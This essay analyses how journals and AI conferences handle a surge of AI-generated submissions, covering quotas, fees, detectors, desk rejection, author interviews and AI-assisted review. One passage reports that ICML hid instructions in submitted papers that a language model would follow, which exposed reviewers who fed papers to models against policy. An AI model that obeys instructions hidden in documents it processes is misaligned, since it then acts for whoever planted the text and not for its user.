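
On 1 July 2026, the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* introduced a stricter cap on submissions. It received 45 to 50 submissions a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026. The editors attribute much of the rise to generative AI, which they say has made manuscripts easier to produce but no easier to evaluate (JPART, 2026). They also hope that authors will check their work more carefully if they can submit less often.

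| | arXiv | JPART, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| New papers allowed | Two a month | Three a year |
| Who uses up a place | The person who submits | Every listed author |
| Effect of rejection | The paper still counts | Two desk rejections end the author's year |

For 2026, JPART allows four submissions and three desk rejections. Papers submitted before July count toward these limits. The policy is a one-year pilot, which the journal and its board will review in June 2027.

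The limit on desk rejections makes the cap tighter for weak papers. If an author's papers each have a 70% chance of desk rejection, there is a 49% chance that the first two are both desk-rejected and the author can't submit a third. If each has a 20% chance, that chance falls to 4%. A paper that reviewers reject counts only towards the cap of three. Authors therefore have good reason to hold back papers an editor might desk-reject, but less reason to hold back a polished paper on a trivial question.

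Applying the limit to every author stops teams from taking turns submitting, but it creates a problem for students. A professor who has written papers with five students can send only three of those papers to JPART in a year. The other two students must submit elsewhere or leave the professor off the paper, which would be dishonest if the professor had done an author's share of the work. Newcomers learn what a journal's editors want partly by getting rejected, and two mistakes now shut them out until January.

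The cap is unlikely to return JPART to its old workload. At 119 papers a month, the journal would receive about 1,430 a year, up from about 575 when the editors took over. To reverse that increase, the cap would have to eliminate 60% of submissions, but few authors can have sent more than three papers a year to one specialised journal. JPART says only that it wants to slow the growth, and admits the policy has drawbacks.

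Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) announced annual quotas per author on 17 June 2026, also because of rapid growth in submissions. By late 2024 it was already receiving around 150 papers a month. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) lists 2,026 reviewers, slightly fewer than the 2,098 a year earlier, though the number of action editors had doubled to 418. If every paper needed three reviews, each reviewer would have written between two and three a year on average, so the load was still manageable before the recent surge.

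An annual quota is harder to wait out than a monthly one. An author who reaches TMLR's limit in March may have to wait until the following year to submit again, by which time a machine learning result can be out of date. Sending the paper to a conference is more attractive, but that moves the reviewing there. Quotas at separate journals also don't limit an author's total. Someone with 30 papers can send three to each of ten journals without breaking any journal's rules, as long as the papers fit the journals' subjects. A shared quota would limit the total, but the journals would have to share records of who had submitted what.

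### Limits at conferences

Computer science conferences had caps before arXiv did. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) lists six that enforced per-author limits in 2025, including CVPR, a large computer vision conference, and AAAI, a general AI conference. When an author exceeded the limit, organisers typically rejected the excess papers in order of their ID numbers. CVPR's limit of 25 affected only people who put their names on an unusually large number of papers.

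Enforcing a limit on papers per author by checking submissions in numerical order can reject more papers than necessary. Suppose each author may submit one paper. Ana and Ben write paper 1 together, Ana writes paper 2 alone, and Ben writes paper 3 alone. The organisers check the papers in order, so they keep paper 1 and reject the other two. If they rejected paper 1 instead, they could keep both of the others. *Accept More, Reject Less* uses optimisation to keep as many papers as possible without letting anyone exceed the limit. On 11 years of ICLR data, its method kept up to 19% more papers than the usual procedure.

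However, keeping the most papers may not be the right aim. In this example, it drops the only collaboration. It also leaves reviewers with more papers to read, though the limit was meant to reduce their workload.

The students of prolific professors have the most to lose from submission limits. Suppose a professor submits 30 papers to a conference with a limit of 25, each written with a different student. If the organisers reject five, the professor loses a sixth of the papers, but five students lose their only submission. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse this unfairness mathematically in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* and warn that early-career researchers can suffer because their co-authors submit too many papers.

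For 2027, ICLR will give authors over the submission limit a week's notice before rejecting any of their papers at random. They can use that week to withdraw their weakest papers. If they don't, the random draw is as likely to remove their best paper as their worst, so the cap doesn't improve average quality.

### Reviewing in return for submitting

Conferences can also ask authors to review in return for submitting. If each paper needs four reviews and its authors write four reviews of other papers, a conference can grow without running short of reviewers. At ICLR in 2026, about a fifth of papers had no author qualified to review, so authors on the remaining papers would have had to write five reviews per paper. If the unqualified share rose to 40%, they would have to write nearly seven.

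The more papers a conference receives from teams with nobody qualified to review, the more reviewing falls on experienced authors who submit. The conference could refuse these papers, but that would shut out newcomers, including those with excellent papers. Teams might also recruit a qualified reviewer as a nominal author, who would then have a reason to rush the reviews, because no conference rejects a team's paper over reviews that are merely dull.

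Most journals have less power to do this, because their authors submit at different times and on subjects that may not match the papers waiting for review. A journal could still refuse new papers from people who repeatedly decline to review, but it would need to allow for illness, heavy teaching and other good reasons.

### Submission fees

Submission fees are less familiar in computer science than in economics and finance, but IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a joint AI conference, set a fee of $100 per paper. It waived the fee if none of the paper's authors appeared on any other submission, and promised to use the money to support reviewers.

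The fee is waived for an author who submits only one paper. If the same author submits a second, neither paper qualifies for the waiver and the author owes $200. A third adds $100. This spares occasional authors and discourages people from submitting extra papers just in case, at least if they pay the fee themselves.

Teams are less likely to qualify for the fee exemption. If each author has a 70% chance of having no other paper at the conference, and these chances are independent, a solo author avoids the fee 70% of the time but a team of five does so only 17% of the time. A student whose co-authors include a supervisor with several submissions always has to pay the fee or find someone else to pay it. For a well-funded laboratory $100 is trivial, so the fee does least to discourage the groups most able to produce papers in bulk.

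A $100 submission fee is a lot of money for many researchers in poorer countries. St. Xavier's University in Kolkata pays a bonus of about $300 for a paper in a top-quarter journal. If a journal charged $100 per submission and accepted a quarter of them, an author would pay $400 on average for each acceptance, more than the bonus. Journals can waive fees for authors in poor countries, but this gives authors elsewhere a reason to add a colleague from an eligible country, and paper mills can claim waivers using their customers' addresses.

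There is still little evidence on whether fees have held back the AI surge, since the modest growth in submissions to economics journals may have other explanations. Journals could test this better by introducing fees at different times and comparing submissions, if they also checked whether rejected or deterred papers appeared elsewhere.

Even a small fee could pay for screening. If arXiv had charged $10 per submission, it would have collected about $400,000 in September 2026, enough to pay someone $50 an hour to spend 12 minutes on each paper. That would relieve the volunteers, but posting to arXiv would no longer be free, and for some authors, making an international payment would be as much of an obstacle as the $10 itself.

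### Journals and servers that closed

*ESAIM: Probability and Statistics* stopped taking new manuscripts for three weeks, from 19 October to 8 November 2026. Sargsyan, in a notice from the publisher EDP Sciences, explains that submissions had risen substantially across the discipline, largely because of AI, and that editors and reviewers were struggling to handle them thoroughly and fairly. The journal still accepted revisions and continued to review the papers it already had. The editorial board planned to use the time to reconsider the journal's scope, its guidance on AI for authors and reviewers, and ways to manage the volume of submissions.

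A three-week pause mostly delays submissions. If the journal received ten papers a week and every author waited, 30 would arrive when it reopened. Authors who need a publication for a job application lose three weeks, but refereeing a mathematics paper can easily take much longer, and they can still post the paper on arXiv to establish that they proved the result first. The main benefit is that the board has time to agree on new rules without falling further behind.

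The journal acted in an initiative with five others in probability and statistics, including *Bernoulli* and the *Electronic Journal of Probability*. Coordination matters because a journal that closes alone sends its authors to its rivals, which may share many of its reviewers. If several journals adopt similar rules, authors have fewer places to submit a paper that breaks them. But a mistake in those rules could keep a good but unusual paper out of many of the field's journals.

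Closing is also easier for a journal that doesn't depend on APCs. *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics* is open access but relies on library subscriptions, so it doesn't lose fees when it accepts fewer papers.

The Center for Open Science paused submissions to its general preprint server, OSF Preprints, indefinitely in August 2025, Cutts reports. Servers run by research communities on the same platform stayed open, so the pause mainly hurt people whose work falls outside those communities.

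SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, narrowed what it accepts. Price (2026) reproduces part of its March 2026 policy, which is meant to keep out fraudulent research, reduce the volume of AI-generated content and lighten the moderators' work. SocArXiv says it does not want to monopolise the field and is happy for authors to take papers elsewhere, such as to aiXiv, which accepts work produced by language models. Researchers can therefore still make AI-generated papers public, while readers who want only human-led research have one less collection to sort through themselves. Authors whose work falls between the two have to persuade a moderator that a person did enough of it.

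## Disclosure rules, screening and desk rejection

Limits and fees prevent some submissions, but journals and conferences still have to sort the rest. Many have started by asking authors how they used AI, because this takes almost no effort.

### What authors have to disclose

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) groups the AI rules of journals, conferences and professional bodies by what they cover. Most policies, including those of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and *Science*, hold that an AI system can't be an author and that the human authors are responsible for everything in the paper. Many publications also require authors to report substantial AI use and to check any text, references or code the AI generated, though some exempt routine language editing.

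Journals differ in what they require authors to disclose. Elsevier's *Journal of Econometrics* asks for a statement at the end of the paper naming the tool and the reason for using it. *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, also asks for the version, the manufacturer, the dates of use and the parts of the manuscript involved. On submission, authors must tell the American Economic Association about any AI help with drafting or editing, while the *Journal of Labor Economics* asks only about writing and substantial rewriting. An author who used a model only to correct grammar would have to tell the association but not the *Journal of Labor Economics*.

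Goldsmith-Pinkham looked up the rules for the top 50 journals in RePEc, an economics database. Twelve had their own guidance, 34 had only their publisher's policy, and he could find no public requirement for the other four. Authors can easily miss a publisher's policy. Wiley requires disclosure, for example, but he found no mention of this when submitting to *Econometrica*, a Wiley journal. University presses issued a charter in November 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured compliance.

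Very few authors disclose AI use in print. An analysis in *PNAS* found disclosures in about 0.1% of 75,172 papers, or roughly 75. Even if only a tenth of the papers had involved AI, 99% of those would lack a disclosure. Some authors may have told the editor privately on a submission form, and others may have used AI only for editing that they didn't have to disclose. These exceptions are unlikely to explain the whole gap between use and disclosure, since most respondents to Wiley's survey said they used AI for help with writing.

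Goldsmith-Pinkham asks what decision a disclosure is supposed to help someone make. A model's name and version matter to a reader who wants to repeat an analysis that used the model, for example to sort thousands of documents into categories. They hardly matter if the author used the model only to shorten the introduction.

A bare statement that the authors used AI also does little to help an editor decide which papers to check more closely. About nine in ten biomedical papers show signs of AI use, so if everyone disclosed it honestly, most papers would be flagged. If editors did check disclosed papers more closely, authors would have a good reason not to disclose. A more useful statement would name the author who checked the references and the one who reran the code, so that the editor could question them.

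Disclosure can also help an editor indirectly, because a false statement is easier to act on than a weak paper. According to *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), failing to declare AI use at ICLR is itself a violation that can lead to desk rejection. The editor still needs a way to show that the statement was false.

### References, identities and datasets

Journals usually check a manuscript first for signs of fraud or carelessness. *This is the Alignment journal development blog series* calls this integrity screening and distinguishes it from desk review by an editor. Software can do much of the screening, but people have to confirm the results.

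References are a good place to start screening because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In 2026, at least three people checked each ICLR paper with flagged references, and the conference desk-rejected every paper in which they confirmed an invented reference. Authors could appeal. ICLR says these checks partly explain why it desk-rejected more papers than usual. Reviewers don't reliably notice such errors. Voss reports that the detection company GPTZero found more than 50 invented claims that several reviewers had missed in ICLR submissions.

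Most journals can still manage the number of papers with invented references. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) cites a Columbia University study in which the share of biomedical papers with at least one invented reference rose from about 4 in 10,000 in 2023 to 57 in 10,000 in early 2026. At the 2026 rate, a journal with 1,000 submissions would receive about six such papers. The study covered published papers, so the rate among submissions is probably higher.

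Identity checks are meant to stop people from submitting under invented names, as happened with most of the AI rewrites that Hong handled. CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, checks that authors who promise to review for its 2027 meeting have a valid ORCID, a free identifier that links researchers to their work, according to CHI's *Papers Review Process*. Anyone can register an ORCID, so it is better evidence of identity when it is linked to a long publication record, which newcomers don't have. Identity checks also don't catch people who buy a paper from a mill and submit it under their own names.

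Publishers also share warnings through the STM Integrity Hub, a service run by their trade association. The Hub compares submissions across publishers, so it can detect when a mill sends the same manuscript to several journals at once, even though each journal sees only one submission. This works less well when the mill uses AI to write a different version for each journal, and there is no duplicate to detect when an author submits their own trivial paper to one journal at a time.

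PLOS, Frontiers and other publishers have introduced rules for papers on open health datasets, the source of many formula papers. Frontiers asks for validation beyond the public dataset, for instance in a separate group of patients. In the earlier example, tests of 2,000 unrelated pairs of measurements and diseases produced about 100 false findings. If each author had to repeat the test in one other dataset, only about five of these findings would pass by chance. If each author could try four other datasets and report only the best result, each false finding would have a 19% chance of passing, and about 19 would pass.

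Validation is much less effective at screening out results that are true but minor. A real but unhelpful link between depression and a blood measurement will probably appear in the second dataset too. The rule still makes such a paper take more work to produce, which may deter authors who want quick publications, but it also excludes honest researchers who have no access to other data. If formula papers became rarer at these publishers, researchers would still have to check whether the authors had switched to other publishers.

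### Detectors as a ground for rejection

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written papers would flag 200 out of 20,000. How much an editor can trust a flag also depends on how many AI-generated papers are submitted. If there are 2,000 and the detector catches 95% of them, about one in ten flagged papers is human-written. If there are only 200 AI-generated papers, more than half of the flagged papers are human-written. At the 0.16% error rate that Pangram's maker reports, the detector would wrongly flag only 32 of the 20,000 human-written papers.

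That figure is for texts with no AI involvement, but a journal that allows AI editing has to worry more about human-written texts that AI has polished. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews. The detectors often labeled reviews as AI-written when a person had written them and a model had only polished the text. At a large conference, even a low rate of such errors would lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations.

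NeurIPS used Pangram to enforce a ban on AI-written papers in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view instead of reporting new results. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes, and had to state how they had used it. Pangram splits a paper into passages of roughly 300 words and scores the paper by the share of passages it flags. NeurIPS (2026) reports that 273 of the 969 submissions (28%) scored 100%.

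The track's chairs worried that a few AI-written sentences could make Pangram flag a long passage, so they reran it on passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The chairs then combined the scores with other evidence.

| Pangram score | Other evidence | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None required | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author had several solo papers, or another desk rejection | 79 | Rejected |
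| At least 50% | Authors denied using AI or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
| 80–90% | None | 123 | Asked for proof |

Disclosure rules directly affected the decision on the 22 papers with false or missing declarations, which is rare. Papers with similar scores whose authors had declared some AI use stayed in the competition.

There is good evidence that Pangram can recognise human writing, as none of 159 papers from a conference held before ChatGPT's release scored even 50%. There is less evidence that it avoids flagging authors who followed the rules. The chairs had a model edit ten human-written passages in several ways that the policy permitted, and Pangram flagged none of the results. With only ten passages, though, the true error rate for any one kind of editing could be as high as 26%. A paper was rejected only if Pangram flagged most of its passages, so scattered errors would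 not cause a wrongful rejection, but a permitted kind of editing that triggered flags throughout a paper could.

The dispute is mainly about who has to prove that a person has checked a paper's ideas, and how. The chairs argued that reviewers cannot tell this from AI-written text, and that the authors should have to show it. They asked 123 authors or teams for proof, which had to be a version history with drafts from before and after the AI edits. Someone who wrote the paper alone but kept no drafts would have found that hard to supply. The 178 rejections could not normally be appealed, so even authors with a complete set of drafts had no ordinary way to present them.

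*When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026) is fairly sympathetic to NeurIPS, because the call for papers had stated the rule clearly and the rejections should not have surprised anyone. It also mentions the objection that detection is a waste of time because AI text will keep changing in ways that evade it. Authors can already run a detector on their own drafts and reword the flagged passages, so those who get caught may increasingly be the careless or honest ones.

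The rule was defensible for papers whose only contribution is a written argument. In a field where the contribution is a proof or an experiment, screening papers by their prose would reject some good research and let through trivial papers typed by hand.

### The editor's reading

Editors who have to judge a paper's content usually do so quickly. Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, describes editors spending 10 to 15 minutes on a paper and rejecting it if they think acceptance is very unlikely. He considers this the most controversial kind of desk rejection, and warns that unusual papers, such as interdisciplinary ones, are at greater risk than incremental ones. A small, competent addition to a familiar subject is easy to recognise as a normal paper, so this kind of screening is poorly suited to reducing an excess of minor results.

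TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days, but by June 2026 it was receiving that many every 19 days, according to Jessica (2026) in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*. At 10 to 15 minutes per submission, an initial reading takes four to seven hours a day, including weekends. 机器之心 reports that TMLR desk-rejected about 6% of submissions in 2023 and now desk-rejects about 53%. Single-author submissions rose 13-fold in a year, while total submissions tripled.

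Some editors now reject papers only because they cannot find reviewers. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes one such case. The journal told Turner and his co-authors that its reviewing capacity had not kept pace with a dramatic increase in submissions. Turner himself had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in six months. Authors learn nothing about their paper from such a rejection, so they will probably submit it unchanged to another journal.

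After submissions rose 58% in two years, CHI (2025) added "assisted desk rejection", in which committee members reject a paper before review for one of four serious weaknesses: too little connection to earlier work, too small a contribution for the paper's length, too little data, or too little detail about methods. People made these judgements in the first year, for the 2026 conference.

Committee members rejected 492 papers in this way and desk-rejected another 485 for more conventional reasons, such as revealing the authors' names or falling outside the conference's subject. Together these were about one in seven of the 6,730 submissions. The breakdown below uses figures from *Insights Into the Papers Track (Assisted) Desk Rejections*, by Mayer, Freeman and Zaga.

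| Subcommittee | Assisted desk rejections | Too little connection to earlier work | Contribution too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 84 | 48% | 44% |
| Learning | 82 | 39% | 40% |
| Understanding people (qualitative) | 35 | 9% | 86% |
| Understanding people (quantitative) | 27 | 81% | 15% |
| All 18 subcommittees | 492 | 48% | 36% |

The rule about small contributions is one of the few screening measures aimed directly at papers that are sound but minor. It accounted for about 180 rejections, or under 3% of submissions, and the subcommittees used it very differently. This may be because qualitative papers made smaller contributions and quantitative ones had weaker links to earlier research, but it seems at least as likely that each subcommittee came to favour one reason for rejection. The overall rate of assisted rejection also ranged from 1.1% in visualisation to 16.6% in health, so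 a borderline paper's chances may have depended on which subcommittee it was sent to.

TMLR has gone further by raising its standard to match what AI can do. Its editors used to ask, roughly, whether a paper was more interesting than a typical class project. From January 2027, they will treat anything an AI system could produce from a few generic prompts as a class project, according to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). They will also ask every author to explain in a sentence or two how the paper fits into their wider research plans. An author with ten unrelated papers would find it harder to write a convincing explanation, though a language model could help.

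The higher standard deals with the problem more directly than any detector, because it applies to a minor result whoever wrote it up. But it requires editors to guess how easily a machine could have done the work. They may guess wrong because a good question can look obvious once somebody has asked it, and their guess will be out of date whenever a better model appears. Encouraging authors to add working software, laboratory experiments or a large training run, as TMLR does, could also favour well-funded teams, even if their questions are no more interesting.

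### Asking the authors

Between 14 and 28 August 2026, Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, informally picked ten submissions that were heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk. 机器之心 reports that one author withdrew the paper, another was too busy, and a third made an appointment but didn't turn up. Shah met the other seven papers' authors, who included students, a faculty member and independent researchers.

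He asked basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, then more detailed ones about formulas, theorems and experimental design. One paper's authors answered everything. Three other papers had authors who could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. The remaining three papers each had a single author, and none of these authors could answer even the basic questions. Two seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third couldn't find where the text supported key results from the abstract.

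After the meetings, two of the authors who had failed the basic questions sent written answers, which Pangram scored as 100% AI. Another author, explaining an analysis method, unintentionally described p-hacking, which means changing the analysis until the result looks statistically significant. Even the paper whose authors answered everything had a serious error in one of its main conclusions. Shah rejected all ten papers but allowed that one to be resubmitted after corrections.

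These interviews show that some people submit papers they can't explain, and the interviews made Shah more confident in the desk rejections his journal was already making. They can't show how many TMLR authors fail to understand their papers, because the sample was tiny, Shah didn't choose it at random, and the journal was already planning to reject every paper in it. He also had no comparison group, such as people whose papers later passed review, some of whom might have forgotten details or struggled to explain them in English. Goldsmith-Pinkham cites these interviews as evidence about ICLR, but they took place at TMLR.

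The interviews for eight papers took 20 to 25 hours, including preparation, and Shah used a language model to help him read the papers. If TMLR did the same for every submission, it would need about 13 people working full time.

Shah and three colleagues therefore built an automated exam called greCAPTCHA. An author uploads a paper and a description of their contribution, and a model generates questions about it, such as why the authors made a choice that the paper doesn't explain, or under what realistic condition the method would fail. Payan and colleagues tested the exam on 31 researchers. Each answered eight questions in 15 minutes about one of their own papers, and eight more about a paper they didn't know.

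The exam distinguished researchers' own papers from unfamiliar ones fairly well. A randomly chosen score for a researcher's own paper had a 90% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen score for an unfamiliar one. The multiple-choice questions were almost useless, because people could search the paper for the answers. Excluding those questions raised the figure to 93%. One participant asked an AI system to explain the unfamiliar paper from beginning to end before the exam, but still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper.

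From January 2027, TMLR plans to make some authors take the greCAPTCHA interview before their papers can go to full review. 机器之心 reports that the interview's lowest error rate was about 20%, which could mean that one in five authors who understand their papers would fail and might be turned away. TMLR could set a lower pass mark, but that would let through more people who don't understand their work. Payan and colleagues advise against treating a poor result as proof of a violation, since an author may have been asked about a co-author's part of the work. Participants worried about slow typists, disabled researchers and people writing in a second language.

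The test compared how people did on their own papers with how they did on papers they had barely seen, so it provides little evidence of how well an author would do after buying or generating a paper and studying it for days. Payan and colleagues would count some of that studying as a benefit, because the author might come to understand the work, but someone who fully understands a trivial paper will also pass easily.

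### AI in the reviews

AI could also help with the reviewing that remains, and many reviewers already use it. ICML tested two policies on this in 2026. Its conservative policy banned language models from every stage of reviewing. Its permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. The organisers randomly assigned the policies among a subset of the papers and reviewers eligible for either one.

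| | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers who said they used a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written | 52.2% | 37.0% |

The policies made almost no difference to acceptance rates, which were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, and those overseeing the process rated them very slightly better. The organisers assigned the policies at random, so this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of reviewers who chose to use AI with those who didn't.

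However, the experiment measured the effect of a policy, and many reviewers didn't follow theirs. Besides the 22.5% who broke the ban, 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to a use it didn't allow, often because of their workload or because they weren't sure what was allowed. These figures come from a voluntary survey with 1,486 responses, and rule-breakers may have been less willing to answer. Pangram found signs of AI in nearly half the reviews written under the ban. Some of those signs could come from grammar checkers, which the policy tolerated, or from detector errors, but the survey probably missed some violations. The two policies might have led to larger differences if everyone had followed them.

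ICML caught some of the reviewers who broke its rules on language models by hiding instructions in the submitted papers, which a model would follow but a human reader wouldn't usually notice. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML then desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers who were also authors had broken the rules. This also penalized co-authors who had done nothing wrong. A hidden instruction gives more convincing evidence than a detector score, though it misses reviewers who paste in only part of a paper. ICLR similarly warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews with invented references could lose their own submissions.

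Some organisers have commissioned AI reviews themselves. AAAI generated one clearly labelled AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that authors and committee members preferred these to human reviews on technical accuracy and suggestions for further research. A survey can show that people found the reviews useful, but authors aren't ideal judges of whether criticism of their own work is accurate.

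Since July 2026, TMLR has been experimenting with adding one AI review to the usual human ones. The AI assesses only whether the evidence supports the claims, and makes no recommendation. This seems a sensible division of labour, because human reviewers miss many errors. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that the organisers had planted. However, a correct but trivial paper should still get a clean AI review. As with formal proofs in mathematics, a clean review could make the paper harder to reject, unless the human reviewers spend the time they save on deciding whether it is interesting.

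CHI is using AI at an earlier stage for its 2027 conference, to grade each submission on originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity. If a submission's grades make it a candidate for an assisted desk rejection, an associate chair reads the paper along with the tool's report, and two more senior people have to confirm a rejection. CHI stresses that people make every decision, but the associate chair sees the tool's criticisms while forming an opinion, so the human judgement isn't independent of the tool.

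In August, Echtler (2026) asked CHI to publish the grading instructions and name the model. Doing so would let outsiders check for bias, such as bias against unfamiliar methods. It would also let authors run the same test themselves and revise their papers until they passed, which is easiest for those who already write with AI.

The grades may also depend on chance. Voss describes a University of Auckland study in which several AI models reviewed 200 ICLR papers, each ten times under identical conditions. GPT-6-Sol, the most consistent, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. Scores stayed within one point for between 91.5% and 100% of papers, depending on the model.

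Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test, although Voss presents failing it as serious. If a model gave each paper its usual score 94% of the time, it would produce ten identical scores for only about 54% of papers. Human judgements also vary a great deal. In the NeurIPS experiment, a second committee accepted only 48% of the papers the first had accepted. A one-point change would matter most for papers near the cut-off, and organisers could reduce the problem by running the model several times and averaging the scores.

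A model can also be consistent without being accurate, since one that gave every paper a 6 would pass the Auckland test. Two human reviewers often make different mistakes, so one can correct the other. If a conference uses a single model for every paper, the model's mistakes will tend to be in the same direction, and repeating the review won't remove them.

### What has been tested

ICML's experiment is unusual. Most organisers have introduced their measures without a comparison group, and several of the most ambitious measures have hardly begun.

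| Measure | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Very low compliance, with no sign that they help editors decide |
| Checks for invented references | In use at ICLR, where people confirm each case |
| Special rules for open health datasets | Announced, with their effect on the total number of formula papers unknown |
| Detection at NeurIPS | Small tests beforehand, but no count of wrongful rejections |
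| Assisted desk rejection by people at CHI | Counts and reasons, but no measure of accuracy |
| AI-assisted desk rejection at CHI | Announced for 2027 |
| Policies on reviewers' use of AI | Randomised experiment at ICML |
| AI reviews | A survey and a benchmark at AAAI, and a trial under way at TMLR |
| Automated author interviews | Tested on 31 researchers, with use at TMLR due in January 2027 |

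Desk rejection is the most important of these to test, because it now eliminates so many papers. Organisers could take a random sample of the papers they were about to reject and send them to full review, without telling the reviewers which papers these were. For CHI's 492 assisted rejections, a sample of 50 with three outside reviews each would take 150 reviews, about a tenth of the reviews that the rejections saved. If the reviewers turned down all 50, the true share of mistakes would probably be below 6%. Reviewers could also score correctness and importance separately. This would show how many rejected papers were sound but minor, and whether reviewers with more time agreed with the editors about which papers didn't matter.
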